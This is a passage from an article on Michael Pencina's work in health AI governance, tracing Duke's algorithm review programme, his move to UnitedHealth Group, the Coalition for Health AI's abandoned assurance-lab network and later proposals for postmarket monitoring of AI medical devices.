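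In the demonstration stage, clinicians would use PREVENT and the reviewers would check whether it improved the clinicians' decisions. Suppose it flagged 200 patients as high risk, and 180 of them already took statins. Even if every prediction were right, it could lead to at most 20 new statin prescriptions. The benefit might also be small if doctors ignored the score or patients did not want another drug.

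The committee keeps monitoring the tool for as long as clinicians use it. PREVENT would be hard to monitor this way, since it takes ten years to learn whether a ten-year prediction was right. In the meantime, reviewers could count events in the first few years and watch for changes in the patients or in how staff record their data. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper, describes ABCDS monitoring as periodic human review with no specified method of detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The paper proposes a rival system with continuous automated checks, so emphasising the gap helps its case.

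### Does such review improve care?

The programme was managing 52 models in 2022, which shows that a large hospital system can track its algorithms and put them through a common process. There is little evidence that patients do better as a result. A stronger test would compare patients' outcomes before and after review began, or between similar hospitals with and without it. It would also help to know how many tools the committee stopped or changed, and why.

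Robert Califf, a Duke medical graduate and former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, told an AI meeting that he knew of no US health system able to validate AI properly, according to the North Carolina Medical Society's *AI's role in health, unanswered ethical questions take center stage*. He was also concerned that a tool tested in one hospital may not work in another. That concern supports Duke's practice of testing tools locally, but it also means that smaller hospitals cannot simply rely on Duke's results.

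Duke has nevertheless tried to spread its method. Before Pencina left, Duke announced a software platform called SAIGE, which he described to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site, as a scalable version of the ABCDS approach. The programme has continued without him. In October 2025 Poon described a single entry point for all technology requests at Duke Health, with extra oversight of AI tools throughout their life, according to *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025).

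### The move to UnitedHealth Group

In the notice of Pencina's departure from Duke AI Health on 30 September 2025, Mary Klotman, dean of the medical school, credited him with making Duke a national leader in the responsible use of AI in health care. She named no successor and said Duke's AI governance group would consider how to organise the leadership. On 1 April 2026, the biostatistician Christopher Lindsell became vice dean for data science and AI (Duke Clinical Research Institute, *Lindsell Named Vice Dean for Data Science and AI*).

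As UnitedHealth's chief AI scientist, Pencina leads data science projects meant to extend the company's responsible use of AI, according to his Duke University profile. He reports to Julie Durham, who leads applied AI at UnitedHealth. In HFS Research's *Fireside chat* (2026), Durham said that the company insures about one in ten Americans and employs or contracts with almost one in eight US doctors. UnitedHealth also sells software to other insurers and hospitals, so his work could affect far more people than it did at Duke.

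UnitedHealth was already investing in AI before he arrived. In May 2025 its technology chief, Sandeep Dadlani, argued for that spending in *UnitedHealth CTO says AI investments can help a health care system* (Kell, 2025). Durham said the company had first concentrated on processing claims, serving its members and delivering care. It is also using AI to speed up prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment in advance. Durham expects the process to become almost invisible to patients.

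The new job raises a conflict of interest that was less acute at Duke. A hospital may lose income if its model wrongly advises against treatment, but an insurer may save money from the same mistake. In KFF's *Is AI Better for Patients?* (June 2026), Chip Kahn interviewed Patrick Conway, the head of UnitedHealth's Optum business, about how AI can put patients first when the same company bears the financial risk and builds the systems that decide who gets care.

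UnitedHealth has its own responsible AI review board, which Durham said vets every new use of generative AI for accuracy and responsible use, with clinicians taking part. Durham also said the number of projects going through the board in the first quarter had risen by 300% in a year. Like Duke's count of 52 models, that figure measures workload and doesn't show how often the board rejects a project.

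Pencina remains an adjunct professor at Duke. After the move, he appeared with Suresh Balu, who runs Duke's health innovation institute, on the Duke Clinical Research Institute podcast episode *From Innovation to Implementation*. They discussed what evidence medical AI should need, how to monitor it, and what to do about models whose reasoning is hard to explain. The papers he has published since leaving are mostly about heart disease, and some of the work probably began at Duke. One, by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), used the records of 554,675 adults to study how fairly PREVENT works across groups of patients. Another examined pregnancy complications and later cardiovascular disease in 59,154 women.

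## How did he enter national health AI governance, and what came of it?

Pencina entered national policy through the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which he helped found and which drew on his work at Duke. At the end of 2023, he and other CHAI leaders proposed a nationwide network of independent assurance labs to test health AI. CHAI dropped the plan in early 2025. Pencina's own proposals from that year focus on helping hospitals manage and monitor the tools they use.

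### How CHAI began

Sources disagree about when CHAI began. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson helped found it in 2021, while he was chief digital health physician at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance* puts its creation in December 2022, after a call earlier that year for more rigorous evaluation of health AI. The first date seems to refer to the founders' early, informal work together, and the second to the coalition that grew out of it. CHAI became a nonprofit in March 2024, with Anderson as its first chief executive.

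In a 2024 podcast from the NIH Collaboratory, a US programme for improving clinical trials, Anderson said that CHAI began with eight people, including himself and Pencina. Pencina said on the same podcast that Duke's ABCDS programme was "a big impetus" for CHAI because he wanted to share Duke's approach. His team had modelled the programme on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates medical devices, and he used to joke that Duke was "playing mini FDA".

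CHAI's first members were mainly academic hospitals. By the time of the podcast it had more than 2,500 member organisations, including large technology companies, startups and health systems serving poorer patients. Pencina also helped run CHAI for a time. Fierce Healthcare's *The future of health AI*, which introduces an interview with both men on the podcast Podnosis, lists him as CHAI's chief operating officer while he was still director of Duke AI Health.

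### What the labs were meant to do

CHAI's leaders set out their plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published online on 20 December 2023. Pencina is the fourth of its nine authors. Two of the others, Troy Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, were federal health officials, and critics later emphasized the government's closeness to CHAI.

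The article mainly criticized the United States for having no public, nationwide way to test health AI objectively and follow its effects on patients. Researchers had produced more than 200 recommendations for reporting on AI models. Many had also run trials, but each study used different criteria, so a hospital could not easily compare two products. Some tools were not regulated at all, including software for billing, scheduling and the early detection of disease.

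Hospitals had a practical reason to want help testing AI tools. David Newman, an executive at Sanford Health, which runs 48 medical centres in the Midwest, told Axios that he had found 22 emails from AI companies in his inbox the day before (*Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*). Sanford tests new tools itself, but Newman said this takes a lot of resources and that smaller health systems could hardly sustain it.

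CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* lists five jobs for a lab:

- measure a model's accuracy and look for bias
- check how well it works in different groups of patients
- simulate what would happen if a hospital used it
- study whether staff find it usable in practice
- keep monitoring it after a hospital adopts it

The simulation would have gone beyond the usual measures of accuracy. *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2024) describes a simulation that takes account of a hospital's policies and how much work its staff can handle. For example, suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a model flags 200 patients, including 40 of the 50, for a sensitivity of 80%. If the nurses have time to check only the 60 patients with the highest scores, and 25 of those have sepsis, the hospital can act on only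 half the cases.

CHAI wanted the labs to build their test sets from real patient data, following FDA guidance on data quality. Anderson expected about 30 labs, spread across the country to cover different kinds of patients. Duke Health's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* named Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the sites. The labs would publish their results in a common format, which Anderson compared to a nutrition label. AI companies could use the results to show that their products worked, and hospitals and insurers could use them to decide what to buy. Rural clinics without their own data scientists would benefit most.

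Shah and colleagues also considered local labs, government labs, commercial labs and giving developers the means to test their products locally. Halamka, who ran the Mayo Clinic's data and AI business, and his colleague Cerrato said that small hospitals would fall behind if every hospital had to set up its own lab, and that commercial labs run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. The JAMA article recommended starting with a few labs that would try different methods.

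### Pencina's case for outside testing

In the podcast, Pencina said hospitals were asking for help with the many tools companies were offering them, and that he hoped CHAI would bring "order to chaos". He wanted a national registry where a hospital could look up any tool, read about other hospitals' experience with it and see whether a CHAI lab had validated it.

In his view, AI developers should share the work of validation, with hospitals monitoring the results and reporting back. He compared AI to a stent, the small tube that holds open a narrowed artery. A manufacturer does not sell a stent and leave the hospital to find out whether it is safe.

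Two months before the lab proposal appeared, Pencina and its lead author, Nigam Shah, had helped write a paper that may seem to conflict with it, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. In the podcast, Pencina cited the paper and said that hospitals "absolutely need" local validation, but that it "cannot be all". A lab can tell a hospital whether a product is worth considering, while only the hospital's own data can show whether it works, and keeps working, on its patients. Still, Pencina's position in the podcast was more moderate than the paper's title.

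Anderson defended outside testing more forcefully. He called it "narrow-minded and shortsighted" to rely on local validation alone, because a hospital would have to buy and configure a tool before finding out it was no good. He also said hospitals' lawyers had begun to demand independent tests because a new federal rule exposed hospitals to legal action over discriminatory algorithms.

On Podnosis, Anderson and Pencina both argued for combining local and federal oversight. Pencina saw CHAI as the place where developers and hospitals would agree on standards, which each hospital would then apply through its own governance.

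He thinks those standards should be stricter where errors could do more harm. In 2025 he commented on a mistake by Med-Gemini, Google's medical AI, in The Verge's *Google's healthcare AI made up a body part*. The model had reported damage to the "basilar ganglia", which do not exist. It had apparently combined the basal ganglia, a region deep in the brain, with the basilar artery. Google called this a misspelling. Pencina thought it was more likely a hallucination, something the model had made up, but said the real question was "what are the consequences of it?" He wanted stronger evidence for riskier and more autonomous systems.

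Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the hospital group Providence, told The Verge that AI in general should meet a much higher standard than a human. Pencina's rule is more practical for a hospital with hundreds of tools, because the hospital can spend less effort on a scheduling program than on one that reads brain scans. But someone has to judge the risk correctly in advance, and the risk of a tool that drafts notes may be underestimated. Shah described a case in which an AI system picked up a false negative cancer result from a doctor's note and kept repeating it.

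Pencina hoped that AI would make insurance claims processing more efficient. But the year before he joined UnitedHealth Group, he told the NIH Collaboratory, "We don't want AI to be used to deny claims."

### The objections

The most damaging charge was that large companies would use CHAI to control the market. In June 2024, Republican members of Congress wrote to the FDA, objecting to the involvement of Google and Microsoft and warning the agency not to hand its work to groups that did not guarantee small businesses a place in their governance. The venture capital firm a16z also argued that established companies could use the labs to keep new ones out. Both a16z, which invests in health startups, and the companies it criticised had a financial interest in the matter.

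Anderson replied that large technology companies had one seat on CHAI's board and startups had another, with an equal vote. CHAI's working groups had 20 to 40 members, and he expected three to five of them to come from the biggest companies. Pencina made a similar point when he welcomed the growing number of startups and smaller companies. Equal votes would help, but they don't fully answer the objection, because a rule that startups have voted for can still cost them more than it costs Microsoft. A large company can spread the expense of testing over many more customers.

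Conflicts of interest were a second difficulty. Duke, Mayo and Stanford develop AI as well as buying it, so a lab at one of them might have to judge a rival's product. CHAI planned to certify labs under ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and Anderson promised that the labs would have no commercial ties to the company whose model they were testing. That would rule out a lab paid by or invested in the developer, but not necessarily one whose parent hospital had a competing model. About 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 to discuss the plan, and they were still asking how labs would disclose such conflicts.

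They were also asking who would pay for the testing. If developers paid, labs would have a reason to please them, and if hospitals paid, the small ones that most needed the results might not be able to afford them. CHAI's founding health systems, including Duke, had pledged $1.25 million, and some startups had agreed to share revenue with it. But CHAI had no settled way to fund the testing, and the revenue-sharing gave it a stake in the success of companies whose work it might have to judge.

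Intellectual property was easier to deal with. A developer may not want a hospital to see how its model works, and a hospital cannot simply hand over its patients' records. In May 2025 CHAI announced a partnership to test developers' heart failure models on anonymised data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The software company BeeKeeperAI would run the models on a secure platform that protected both the models and the data. The partnership could test a model on nationally representative data but could not validate it for an individual hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

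### How the plan ended

In early 2024, Anderson told Healthcare Innovation (*CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*) that he expected the 30 labs to be in place that year. A senior Biden administration official then announced that the government would launch a national network, and Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that he did not know what the announcement meant. By October, he was promising two labs by the end of the year.

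Anderson later said that the plan collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, after a series of conversations with hospitals. One of the richest hospitals in the country had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. CHAI concluded that hospitals needed more help managing AI they had already bought than choosing what to buy. It did not announce the change until June 2025, when Anderson was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead".

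Anderson has since called the labs a misstep. He said CHAI had wrongly assumed that doctors and nurses would be most interested in testing before purchase, when they wanted monitoring afterwards. Pencina has not put it so strongly. Anderson's explanation leaves out the unanswered questions about money and conflicts of interest, which would have been a problem for the labs even if hospitals had wanted them.

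In place of the labs, CHAI endorsed companies that help hospitals manage their AI. One of them, Signal1, sells software that tracks how a hospital's AI tools are performing. This is useful, but it is not the independent testing CHAI had promised. In February 2026, CHAI told the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified.

By then CHAI had lost the federal government's support. In October 2025 Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of health, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, accused it in the *Washington Examiner* of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of impartial advice and that taxpayers would not fund assurance labs. Their superior, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel".

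Tazbaz and Tripathi did have ties to CHAI. They had helped write the 2023 proposal and then sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members until both resigned in July 2024. But CHAI had already given up the labs by the time of the attack, which Anderson said came as a surprise after months of meetings that the Trump administration had requested. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI soon afterwards, but Anderson said no health care providers did.

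### What Pencina proposed next

In June 2025, the month CHAI announced its change of direction, Pencina, Silcox, Economou-Zavlanos and McClellan published *Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* in *JAMA Health Forum*. They described how outside organisations could help hospitals train staff, govern AI locally, check that people follow the rules and gather evidence. Under the 2023 plan, outside organisations would mainly have tested products and published the results. An organisation that works alongside a hospital can adapt to local conditions, but it may be less willing to report that a tool is failing because the hospital is its client.

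In September 2025, *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposed a system for monitoring AI medical devices after FDA review. Coleman and Pencina wrote the paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy research group. One advantage they claimed for the system was that it would not require a "massive financial investment" in new, independent testing. They described assurance labs as one of several approaches that had important ideas but also limitations.

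They were concerned that AI devices can give different answers to the same input. Some devices change because they keep learning from new data. For these, the manufacturer's original test would be repeated at intervals, which would grow longer if the results stayed stable. Other devices have randomness built into their design, as language models often do. Hospitals would use their electronic records to monitor these for errors, safety problems and declining performance. Low-risk devices would need no extra checks.

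| | Assurance labs (2023) | Postmarket surveillance (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Independent labs | Manufacturers and hospitals, with broad goals set by the FDA |
| When | Before purchase, then in use | After FDA review |
| Data | Test sets built from patient records | The manufacturer's original test data and results from hospitals |
| Tools covered | Health AI generally, including administrative tools | Mainly medical devices with unpredictable outputs and at least medium risk |

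The registry Pencina had wanted in 2024 survived in a new form. Hospitals using the same device would pool summary results to see whether a problem was widespread or confined to one site. This would not require hospitals to share individual patients' records or manufacturers to reveal their code.

The newer plan is cheaper, but it has gaps. Repeating the original test shows whether a device has changed, not whether it suits a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data. Coleman and Pencina allow for further tests on hospital data, which would add to the cost. Participation would also be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because early warnings could help them avoid lawsuits, but a shared record of malfunctions could also give patients evidence to use against them.

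The plan is also less useful for the tools that the 2023 JAMA paper raised concerns about. Coleman and Pencina acknowledge that the FDA does not review sepsis predictors that hospitals build for themselves or software that automates prior authorisation, and that nobody is clearly responsible for checking these tools. They say their model could cover devices not yet on the market, but it mainly concerns products that have passed through the FDA.

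Others are still pursuing the idea of independent labs. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a smaller version for heart disease. *Misaligned by design*, a proposal for primary care in the Nordic countries and Europe, borrows the American network's plan for outside audits and continuous monitoring but would give the job to existing medicines agencies, device certifiers and research networks. Public agencies would have a clearer mandate than CHAI did, but the work would still need funding.

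### CHAI in late 2026

CHAI is still active under Anderson, but it is unclear whether Pencina still has a role there. In July 2026, CHAI began a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI (PYMNTS, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*, 2026). In August, it formed a group to write guidance on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI models and on using those models for defence (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

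With federal regulation stalled, several states are setting up "sandboxes", supervised schemes for trying out health AI. Anderson said in December that the industry's biggest obstacle was a lack of proof that its tools work, rather than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).
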